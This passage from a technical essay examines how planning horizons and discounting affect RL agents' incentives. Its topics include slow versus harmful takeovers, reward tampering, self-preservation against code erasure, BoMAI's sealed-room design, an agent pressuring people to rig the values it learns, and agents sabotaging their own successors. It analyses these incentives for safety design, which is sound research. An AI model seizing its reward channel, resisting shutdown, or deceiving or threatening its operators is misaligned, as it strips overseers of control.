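In the immediate and harmless case, the agent gets 1 per step from now on. In the slow case, it gets nothing for 10 steps while it prepares, then 1 per step for ever. In the harmful case, it gets 1 per step for 10 steps and nothing afterwards. ("Harmful" here means harmful to the agent's own later reward. The designer loses out in all three.) The discounted values are:

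| γ | Ordinary task | Immediate and harmless | Slow | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 90.4 | 9.6 |

The immediate takeover is always worth twice as much as the ordinary task. The slow takeover is better than the task only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.5, which is the γ^L condition again and requires γ to be above about 0.933. The harmful takeover is better than the task only if γ¹⁰ is less than 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.933. A short horizon therefore makes the agent avoid slow takeovers but favour quick, harmful ones.

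The slow takeover raises the agent's long-run reward from 0.5 to 1, so a short-sighted agent that sticks to its task fails to maximise long-run reward, which benefits its designer. The harmful takeover reduces long-run reward to zero, so a short-sighted agent that carries it out leaves both itself and its designer worse off.

Some takeovers are worthwhile only for agents with intermediate discount factors. Suppose the ordinary task gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while a takeover requires 2 unrewarded steps of preparation, then gives 1 per step for 20 steps and nothing afterwards. The takeover has the higher discounted return for γ between about 0.71 and 0.96. Shortening the horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99 could therefore give it an incentive to take over that it didn't have before.

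The threshold for γ also depends on the chance of failure. Suppose a slow takeover succeeds with probability 0.8, and failure means no reward ever again. The threshold then rises from 0.933 to about 0.954. If the chance of success is 0.5 or less, no γ below 1 makes the attempt worthwhile. Making a takeover difficult can therefore protect against agents with any planning horizon.

Other kinds of planning limit change the results. An agent that adds up rewards over a fixed number of future steps and ignores later ones attempts the slow takeover only if it looks more than 20 steps ahead. If this window moves forward with each step and is longer than 10 steps, the agent never carries out the harmful takeover, because its best plan is always to wait until the last 10 steps of the window. This is the same mistake that left the fruit on the tree, but here it prevents harm.

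An episode with a fixed end has the opposite effect. In a 100-step episode, the ordinary task yields a total reward of 50. An agent that works for 90 steps and then uses the harmful takeover for the last 10 collects 55, because the damage comes after rewards stop counting. Lengthening the episode postpones the harmful takeover but doesn't prevent it, however long the episode is.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

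In the first model, an agent that uses the delusion box runs no risk of being destroyed. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They compare the reward maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They argue that a reward-maximising agent and a survival-maximising agent behave identically if the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", and if the original agent can set its reward to 1 while still receiving true information about the world. A simpleton is a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The original agent therefore gets the maximum reward at exactly those steps where its code is intact, so the best policy for maximising reward is also the best policy for surviving.

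Because the two agents have the same horizon function, this result holds for any horizon. But the horizon determines which threats the agent will act to prevent. Suppose something will erase its code in 100 steps, and the agent can stop it only by acting now and giving up one step's reward. An agent with discount factor γ would give up 1 to gain γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ), which is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.967. With γ = 0.9, the gain is less than a thousandth of one step's reward, so the agent does not prevent the erasure. An agent whose window ends after 50 steps would ignore the threat even if it could prevent it without giving up any reward. Short-sighted agents of both kinds still avoid immediate destruction, so a designer who wanted to switch one off would face less resistance by arranging it well in advance.

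The result also depends on the range of rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for agents like AIXI, dying is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, so an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it at once, as long as another action offers some reward. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent seeks it. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices in an endless task, but here it can reverse them, because the value of death stays at zero.

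The reversal doesn't depend on the horizon, since a sum of negative rewards is negative under any positive weights. This means that the drive to survive in Ring and Orseau's agent comes from the scale of the reward. If the box could raise the reward no higher than −0.1, the agent would prefer erasure to the highest reward it could give itself. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire that makes an agent terminate itself if it becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous.

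Ring and Orseau also found a reason to doubt that an agent still learning about its environment would protect itself as well as one that already understands it, although they think it reasonable to expect the two to end up behaving alike. The learning agent, AIXI, only ever observes its own survival, so its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, even if the true risk is high. It may still believe that other paths would be fatal, so it might avoid imagined dangers while neglecting real ones.

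Caution can also become permanent. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. After enough experience of this, the agent never takes that action again, so it never learns if the action later becomes safe.

### An episodic agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) tried to use a short horizon as a safeguard in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. By "unambitious" they mean that their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), has no use for power over the outside world. The extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes the behaviour they wanted to avoid. An AIXI rewarded through a computer keyboard would probably come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends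 on which key someone presses. It would then take control of that key if it could gain enough power to do so.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has at most m steps, and BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the undiscounted sum of the rewards left in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward.

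The informal argument for BoMAI's safety is that it can't affect anything outside the room while the door is closed. Once the door opens, the operator might carry its influence into the world, but by then it has already received all the rewards it is trying to maximise. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase its reward for the episode.

In terms of the three cases, the room ensures that any takeover from outside would take longer than the episode, and the agent gives no weight to rewards after the episode ends, so the takeover is worthless to it. This requires a strict cut-off, because an agent that discounted future rewards would still give some weight to those in later episodes, and a large enough reward could outweigh the delay.

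BoMAI pursues reward over a short horizon but learns from all past episodes. Because a short horizon discourages exploration, Cohen and colleagues' design sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses the actions while BoMAI learns from the results. The probability of a handover is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it.

The first theorems, on performance, show that BoMAI needs the mentor less and less, because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. In the limit, it collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI starts with. To satisfy that assumption, BoMAI has to simulate an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody could run it in practice.

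The informal argument has a gap that the safety theorem must address. The operator may consider an episode's rewards final, but they are also numbers stored in a computer's memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number the memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all past experience equally well. If BoMAI believes the second model, it could have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the stored number, even though the operator would do so after leaving the room, when the episode is over.

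Cohen and colleagues steer BoMAI away from such models by penalising any model that needs a lot of memory to compute an episode's rewards from its actions. A model's starting weight is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of this memory. With β = 0.5, ten extra units cut the weight to about a thousandth. The penalty ignores memory used between episodes, so a model in which reward depends only on the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A model in which the outside world can change the reward has to simulate that world during the episode to compute the reward, which should take more memory.

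Cohen and colleagues' second major assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only safe models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A severe penalty would presumably also make the true model start further behind simpler, false ones, since it needs some memory too.

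The evidence for the memory assumption is limited, and Cohen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that agents in larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that modelling a bigger system takes more memory. But the theorem depends on the minimum memory needed for a nearly perfect model of a room and the world around it, and the leaderboard results provide little evidence about that.

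The short horizon is necessary but does little by itself, and the design depends mostly on the physical isolation and the assumption about memory. If BoMAI valued rewards from later episodes, it could use the operator to prepare for them. But even with a short horizon, it might gain control of its reward from outside within a single episode if the room were not sealed. And if it believed the wrong model of its reward, it could have a reason to act on the outside world despite the sealed room and the short horizon.

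The design also does not prevent takeovers inside the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, so its answers will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can notice bad answers and adjust the system, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. They are more concerned that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. However, they argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once the door opens. This is plausible if the operator recognises the threat, but less reassuring if BoMAI has already deceived them.

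There are only informal arguments that BoMAI is safe before it settles on safe models. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could deliberately demonstrate this.

### Short horizons as an escape from reward tampering

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a more general argument about agents that learn their goal from observation. When a designer sends a large reward to signal that something in the world is good, the agent has to infer what that thing is. It may conclude that the good thing is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove this wrong.

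Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards are consistent with two models, one in which reward equals the number on the box and one in which it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will learn that the second model is correct. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

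The argument needs six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally when it is uncertain, including by gathering information when that is worthwhile. It must not start out strongly biased towards the intended model. (Cohen says a chess program probably would have this bias, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a signal to intercept.) Experiments must have little downside for the agent. Some sequence of actions must allow the agent to take control, and it must be able to beat the people trying to stop it.

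A short horizon undermines the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward, because each one takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. The trade-off is the same as with the slot machines. For example, an agent that earns 0.5 per step would give up one step's reward for a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to get 1 per step only if its γ were above about 0.91 (these figures are illustrative, not Cohen's). But an experiment that sacrificed no reward would be worthwhile for any agent that gives some weight to the step after it.

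Cohen agreed in the interview that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as the argument predicts. He found it hard to imagine that an agent maximising reward over the next hour would try to take over the world, but he was nervous about extending the horizon much further. The 2022 paper raises concerns about five recent approaches to the problem: myopia, imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, risk aversion, and quantilization, which limits how hard an agent optimises.

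Cohen mentioned that something physical has to mark the end of the horizon. If that is a clock, the agent might gain more reward by breaking it. Designers then have to consider how long breaking the clock would take, which may be far less time than taking over the world. BoMAI's stored rewards have a similar problem, because a limit on what the agent counts is only as secure as the device that enforces it. A discount factor needs no clock, because it is part of the agent's calculation, but it never cuts off the future completely. Cohen prefers to combine a short horizon with isolation, as in BoMAI, so that taking control is impossible as well as unrewarding.

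In the same interview, Cohen argues that a far-sighted agent would not simply hack its own reward, because people would notice and shut it down. It would first make its position secure, and would keep adding protection even if this only reduced the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. A short-sighted agent has much less reason to wait, so it might tamper more openly. The harmful takeover in the table gives the agent maximum reward for 10 steps before it is shut down, and an agent with γ below 0.933 prefers this to its ordinary task. For the people in charge, this is probably the better failure, because it happens early and they can still correct it, though that is less reassuring if the agent can do serious damage in 10 steps.

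Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to optimise over a short horizon while rewarding it with approval that takes the long term into account. The short horizon is meant to keep the agent from learning multi-step plans for gaining reward in unintended ways.

The interviewers also asked Cohen about an objection from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, training uses reward to select among possible agents, and the resulting agent need not want reward or even represent it. Similarly, a breeder who keeps only the dogs that best perform a trick may end up with dogs that do it well but have no interest in how they were chosen. Such an agent would have no reason to take over its reward signal, however far ahead it planned.

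Cohen replied that this can't be true of an agent that has to work out new tasks as it goes. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games needs some observation, such as the score, from which to learn what counts as success in each one. That observation serves as reward, even if it isn't called that, and the agent could interfere with it. Cohen accepts that an agent trained for one narrow task might never consider doing so. His reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goal from a signal after training ends, though whether interfering is worthwhile for them still depends on the length of their horizon.

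## Formal models of value learners with limited foresight

Value learners also learn their goal from signals they could interfere with, but they may gain nothing by producing a false signal, because they treat signals only as evidence about their goal. The standard definition of a value learner assumes an agent that plans all the way to a final step, which no real agent can do in a complicated world.

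### Dewey's equations

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey defines each agent by the value it gives to its next action. Let k be the current step and m the last step the agent counts. A history, written h, is the full record of the agent's actions and observations up to step m. For a reward maximiser,

value of an action = sum over h of P(h | action) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

and for a value learner,

value of an action = sum over h of P(h | action) × [sum over U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

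P(h | action) is the probability of history h, given everything so far and the action being considered. U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is the score it gives h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given the evidence in h.

In the reward maximiser's equation, m is only the step at which the sum ends. The value learner's equation also uses m to determine which beliefs count, because the agent scores each possible future by what it would believe at step m, after seeing all the evidence up to then.

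Charlie Steiner's essay *Value learners & wireheading* shows why it matters whether an agent scores its plans by its present or later beliefs. A drone has to bring someone a sandwich, and it considers the person equally likely to be at home or at work. If it scores its plans by its present beliefs, finding out where the person is has no benefit, because neither destination looks better. If it scores them by its later beliefs, finding out is useful because it leads to a correct delivery.

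The part in square brackets depends only on h. Steiner points out that a value learner is therefore equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function over complete histories, with the rules for learning built into the scores that function gives them.

### What a false reading is worth

A reward maximiser can raise its score by falsifying the sensor reading. A value learner treats the reading as one entry in its history, so falsifying it helps only if this shifts the agent's belief towards a utility function that it can satisfy more easily. The history also records what the agent did to the sensor, so a sensible rule for P(U | h) can disregard the reading. If the drone delivers a sandwich to the wrong address, forging the customer's thanks does not correct the delivery.

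This protection depends on the rule for evidence. Suppose the drone can always deliver to the home, but only half its deliveries to the office get past reception. If it never asks for the address, it should go to the home and will have a 50 per cent chance of success. An honest answer raises this to 75 per cent on average. If the drone can pressure the customer into saying "home", and its rule counts the answer as evidence, it expects to succeed every time. Over n deliveries, asking gains it n/4 successes and rigging the answer gains another n/4. If the two take equal effort, a horizon long enough to justify asking also justifies rigging.

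Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when certain agents have this kind of incentive to influence the values they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. Steiner proposes testing for this incentive by asking whether the agent would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites its teachers' brains. To remove the incentive, he suggests having the agent predict future lessons with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. He admits this is a strange sort of doublethink, but such an agent would still want to learn, for example by playing practice rounds that don't count towards its score.

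### Hibbard's agent and Everitt and Hutter's

In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent builds a model of the world from its observations and applies its utility function to that model instead of to a reward reading. A false reading changes the observations but not the things the agent values, so even an agent that plans one step ahead gains nothing from it.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares his formal agent's choices with his own decision not to become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his family, which he values now. His decision requires foresight that the formal agent doesn't need, because someone who looked only an hour ahead would foresee the pleasure but little of the damage. Hibbard also notes that his agent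 needs an accurate model, though he thinks agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

A designer still has to write the utility function for Hibbard's agent. Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that could learn this function from rewards, but found that treating reward as evidence about it is not enough. In their model, the true utility function assigns a reward to each state of the world, but the agent sees only a reading of that reward, which it may have altered. After seeing a reading r in some state, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign exactly r to that state. Its expected utility is then also r, so it ranks actions as a reward maximiser would.

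Their example is a chess program with two candidate utility functions. Both give 0 to a neutral position. The true one, to which the program assigns a probability of 2/3, gives −1 to a loss. The other, with probability 1/3, gives it +1. The program can lose on purpose and set its reading to 1. Only the second function fits a loss with a reading of 1, so the program becomes certain that losing is good and expects a utility of 1.

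Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The agent makes two forecasts of its next reading, one from its knowledge of how the world and its sensors work, and one from its beliefs about utility. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action might lead to. The constraint forbids the program from losing and fixing the reading at 1, because the first forecast makes a reading of 1 certain while the second gives it a probability of only 1/3. Losing without fixing the reading is permitted, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

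The constraint still allows learning. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They also tested the design in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. The reward maximiser always chose a state with a reading falsified to the maximum, while the constrained agent usually had only states with unfalsified readings to choose from.

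Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, not evidence that arrives over many steps. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and the researchers have only partial suggestions for ensuring this. Another difficulty is that the agent may adopt a utility function that values the reading itself, like the camera model in Cohen's argument. This function fits every possible reading, so no evidence counts against it, and the agent avoids it only if it considers the function very unlikely from the start.

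### Looking only N steps ahead

Dewey's equation fixes the last step m in advance, but a practical agent would probably use a moving window of N steps. Steiner argues that such a value learner would want to interfere with its later selves. At step 0, it cares about what happens up to step N, but at step 1 it will also care about step N+1 and may give up something earlier to improve it. The agent at step 0 would therefore prefer its next self to look only N−1 steps ahead, the one after that N−2, and so on.

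An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can make a plan that it later wants to abandon. For example, suppose an agent has a supply of seeds. At each step, it can eat one for a reward of 1, or plant one and receive a reward of 2 three steps later. It looks three steps ahead, so at step 0 it counts the rewards from step 0 to step 3. A seed planted at step 0 gives its reward within that window, but one planted at step 1 gives its reward at step 4, which is too late to count. The agent therefore plans to plant once and then eat. But at step 1 its window extends to step 4, so it will want to plant again, and the same happens at every later step.

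| What the later selves do | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total in window | Each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep looking three steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Look two steps ahead, then one, then none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The agent calculates that shortening its successors' lookahead would gain it 3 units of reward, and it would give up almost that much to do so. If the change is permanent, its long-run reward falls by half. An agent that doesn't foresee the conflict does better. It plants at every step, always expecting to start eating at the next one, and earns a reward of 2 per step.

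The discussion below Steiner's essay gives a human version. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan that falls due after three years and spends the money on pleasure. Then he realises that in two years he will care about the three years after that. His later self will be worrying about repayment or hiding abroad, which spoils the third year of fun. By his present standard, the better plan is to take the loan and make sure that his later self doesn't worry about it.

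These problems also arise without value learning. The seed-planting agent knows its reward exactly, and the hedonist knows what he enjoys. A pure reward maximiser with the same moving window has the same reason to interfere, because any moving window is time-inconsistent. The conflict disappears with a constant discount factor and no cut-off. The agent then plants whenever 2γ³ > 1 (γ above about 0.79), and its later selves agree with its choice for any γ. Dewey's original agent has no conflict either, because its last step is fixed.

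Value learners may still find the problem harder to avoid. Dewey's utility functions score whole histories, and that score need not be a sum of per-step amounts, so a discount factor may have nothing to multiply. The exact calculation also covers every candidate utility function and every possible history, so a working version has to approximate it. Steiner calls many simple approximations "sticky" because an agent that judges by its current approximation sees any later change to it as a corruption of its values.

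### Estimating what lies beyond the window

The usual fix, also used in Go programs, is an evaluation function that estimates how good the position is where the lookahead ends. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, as long as it ranks the options correctly. In the seed example, the agent could assign a value to each seed still in the ground when its window ends. The correct value is 2, but any value above 1 makes planting better than eating at every step, so the agent and its later selves agree. With a value below 1, the conflict between them returns.

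In a complicated world, nobody can check that a value learner with limited foresight always tracks long-run reward. Steiner worries about a sufficiently clever and self-aware Go program that judges its later self by its present estimates. It would expect its later self to evaluate positions differently, and therefore "wrongly". Even if it couldn't rewrite itself, it might play a weaker move to limit its later self's options.

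A program that treated its estimates as fallible guesses about winning would favour a later version of itself with better estimates. Steiner agrees that an agent should be able to care about the real goal rather than its approximation, but he has no general design for one. He suggests an agent that identifies a few important consequences of each action and chooses based on those, but concedes that proving anything good about such an agent would be difficult.

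### The price of learning values

A short horizon can also stop a value learner from learning. Suppose a delivery agent is unsure which of two addresses is right, can reach both easily, and never hears whether a parcel arrived. Each successful delivery is worth 1, and asking for the address costs c. Without asking, it succeeds half the time. With the answer, it always succeeds. If there are n deliveries within its horizon, asking is worth n × (1 − 1/2), so it asks only if

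c < n/2

An agent that counts ten deliveries ahead will give up at most 5 units of reward to ask. If asking takes 10 units, it doesn't ask, and if its window moves forward with each delivery, it never will. Over 1,000 deliveries it succeeds about 500 times, and asking at the start would have earned it a net 490 units more. An agent with Dewey's fixed last step would ask immediately if all 1,000 deliveries came before that step, but would no longer be willing to ask once 20 or fewer remained. With a constant discount factor γ and one delivery per step, the most reward an agent will give up to ask equals half its effective horizon. This limit is 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99.

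The horizon matters much less if the agent finds out whether each delivery succeeded, because its first attempt then reveals the address. Asking saves it half a delivery on average, however many remain, so it asks only if c is below 1/2. Limited foresight is therefore most harmful where the agent must give up reward to learn what people want and ordinary experience won't correct a wrong guess.

An evaluation function applied at the end of the planning window could make the agent willing to give up more to learn the address, but only if the function accounts for what the agent knows. If 990 deliveries lie beyond the ten in the window, knowing the address is worth another 495. A function that considered only the drone's position and battery would leave out this value. Go programs don't have this problem because the winning condition is specified from the start.

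### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The seed-planting agent had a reason to change its later selves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers the general case of an agent that can rewrite its own policy or utility function, and shows that whether it will do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Whose later actions it predicts | Changes to itself |
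|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present or its altered self's | Seeks them |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its altered self's | Avoids harmful ones |

In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program does this because its future self will then be perfectly satisfied. An ignorant program sees no difference between changing its utility function and keeping it, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic program keeps its utility function because it foresees that its altered self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standard. It might still tamper with the chessboard program that produces its readings,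 since the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself.

*Model-based Utility Functions* had similarly concluded that an agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. That proof assumes the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

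Their result holds for any constant discount factor γ below 1, however short-sighted the agent. The seed-planting agent is realistic in their sense, because it predicts what its altered selves would do and judges the outcome by its present objective. But its window moves, so the foresight that protects an ordinary agent's goals leads this one to sabotage its successors.

Realistic agents can also refuse to learn. Suppose a delivery agent thinks the home address is right with probability 0.6 and treats its current probabilities as its final utility function, scoring 0.6 for going to the home and 0.4 for going to the office. If it learns the right address, it will go to the home with probability 0.6 and to the office with probability 0.4. By its present scores, that is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 per delivery, which is less than the 0.6 it gets by always going to the home. It would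 give up as much as 0.08 per delivery to switch off its own learning. Dewey's agent scores the same plans by the beliefs it will have at the end, so it gains 0.4 per delivery from learning the right address. Everitt and colleagues warn about value learners like the first agent, whose utility function itself changes as evidence comes in.

### Which errors grow

All these results assume an agent that never makes a bad choice by its own standard. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. One of its agents accepts any plan whose discounted value at the start is within a small amount ε of the best. If this agent can rewrite itself, its later performance may fall short by far more than ε. When it first makes its plan, it multiplies a loss t steps after the start by γᵗ, so a loss as large as ε/γᵗ can still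 be within its tolerance.

With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can earn from any point is 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that. The agent could begin by rewriting itself into a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing for ever. Seen from the start, this loses less than 0.01. If ε remains a thousandth of the maximum, the total loss can begin after these delays:

| γ | Effective horizon | Steps before the agent may earn nothing |
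|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 |

The delay is roughly seven effective horizons in each case, so a longer horizon postpones the collapse but does not rule it out. The collapse is not a failure by the agent's own discounted standard, but Tětek and colleagues point out that it matters to designers who care about the long run and added a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

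They find that a wrong discount factor does not compound in this way. The ability to rewrite itself does not increase the worst-case loss of an agent that discounts too steeply but otherwise chooses perfectly. The agent and its later selves share the same γ, so it sees no advantage in changing them. Nor does this ability increase the worst-case loss of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function.

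Tětek and colleagues study the case where the compounding errors are the worst choices within the tolerance ε, and leave a full analysis of random errors to later work. Their theorem shows how badly such an agent could behave, but not how often agents would behave that badly.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose the designer's discount factor is 0.999 and the agent's is 0.99, so the agent puts half its weight on the first 69 steps. The agent can choose either 1 per step for 69 steps followed by nothing, or nothing for 69 steps followed by 1 per step for ever. It is almost indifferent and may take the early rewards. Under the designer's discount factor, that choice loses about 87 per cent of the value of receiving 1 at every step, and the agent's long-run reward is zero.

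A shorter horizon can also protect an agent from errors in its model of the world. If its predictions may be wrong by one percentage point at every step, the bound in Tětek and colleagues' paper limits the loss to about 17 per cent of the maximum when γ = 0.9, but to almost the full maximum when γ = 0.99. The true worst-case loss may be as little as half the bound. The best γ for an agent with an imperfect model can therefore be lower than the one its designer cares about.

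### Learning values from short-sighted people

In some cases, the person whose values the agent is trying to learn may have the short planning horizon, rather than the agent itself. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions, usually on the assumption that they plan well and discount future rewards at a constant rate. Someone who intends to diet tomorrow but eats a doughnut when tomorrow comes does not fit that assumption.

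Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled inconsistent planners explicitly. In models of this kind, a person's choices come from a game between their selves at different times. A person who foresees a temptation may take a longer route to avoid it, and an observer who ignores the conflict between these selves could wrongly conclude that the person prefers the longer route.

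*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as two systems that are always present. System 1 is fast and impulsive, and assigns a reward of 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a kale smoothie. System 2 is deliberate, and assigns −1 to the doughnut and 1 to the kale. System 2 makes the final choice, but overruling system 1 reduces system 2's reward by ψ times the reward that system 1 loses. If the snack is available now, the doughnut is worth −1 to system 2 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2.

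System 1 discounts with γ = 0.6 and system 2 with γ = 0.99. If the person chooses today what to eat one step later, system 1 discounts the meal more than system 2 does, so the limit on ψ rises from 2 to 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and commits to kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich then simulated people with ψ = 5 walking around a grid with one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Those who started near the doughnut ate it. Others walked around it to reach the kale, in some versions keeping well away. He gave an ordinary inference program 50 walks from each starting square and the true discount rates. The program still inferred that these people's goals included doughnuts, because its model had no other explanation for why people near the doughnut ate it. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer a doughnut when system 2 would prefer nothing.

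Programs that used the correct two-system model inferred the correct preferences. Programs that used an incorrect version also sometimes failed, depending on whether it was a version in which system 1 foresees system 2's later choices. The walkers were simulated, so the experiment shows how inference fails if people make decisions this way, but doesn't establish that they do.

The model also assumes that system 2's goals are the person's true ones. Peysakhovich presents this as an advantage over models with a different self at each time, where someone has to decide which self's welfare counts. But his model also needs an assumption about whose goals count, because the data don't determine it. A value learner that asks people what they want instead of watching what they do has the same problem. The person with ψ = 3 will request kale if asked the day before and a doughnut if asked at the table.

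## Simulations of short-sighted agents

Peysakhovich used simulated grid walkers to model people. Other researchers have simulated short-sighted agents to study the agents themselves, usually in worlds small enough to calculate the best possible behaviour and measure how far each agent fell short of it.

### A small reward now or a large one later

Several of these experiments use AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for scaled-down relatives of AIXI. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) built a world with two actions. One returns the agent to the starting state and gives a reward of 4. The other moves it one state onwards and gives no reward, except on every sixth consecutive onward move, when it gives 1,000. The agent knew these rules, so only its discounting and the quality of its planning could limit its performance.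 It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions, focusing on those that look promising.

Over 200 steps, the agents behaved as follows:

| Discounting | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ of 0.4 or less | Always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric, γ of 0.6 or more | Always moves onwards | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Always plans to start moving onwards at the next step | 792 |
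| Power, β = 1.01 | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly moves onwards | 15,412 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two actions. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to the search, which is inexact and performs poorly when two plans have similar values. With these payoffs, an exact planner would move onwards for any γ above about 0.36, so the search probably explains the poor result at 0.4 as well.

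Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's weight is 1/(1 + κ × delay). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then make six onward moves, so it never set off. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". They counted an action as time-inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. They found none at the other values of κ they tried, between 1 and 3, or under geometric or power discounting. In Lattimore and Hutter's theory, hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent whatever the value of κ, but inconsistent weights change what an agent does only when its options are close in value.

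The exact value of κ at which behaviour changes is doubtful. The paper reports far-sighted behaviour above 1.8 and short-sighted behaviour below it, although a larger κ makes discounting steeper. Using the printed formula and payoffs, the agent should start to procrastinate only when κ is above about 8. With κ = 10 and a ten-step plan, which has room for one large reward, setting off now is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking the reward of 4 first and then setting off is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4, while waiting for two steps is worth only 18.4. The agent therefore prefers to start at the next step, but the values are the same when that step comes, so it delays again.

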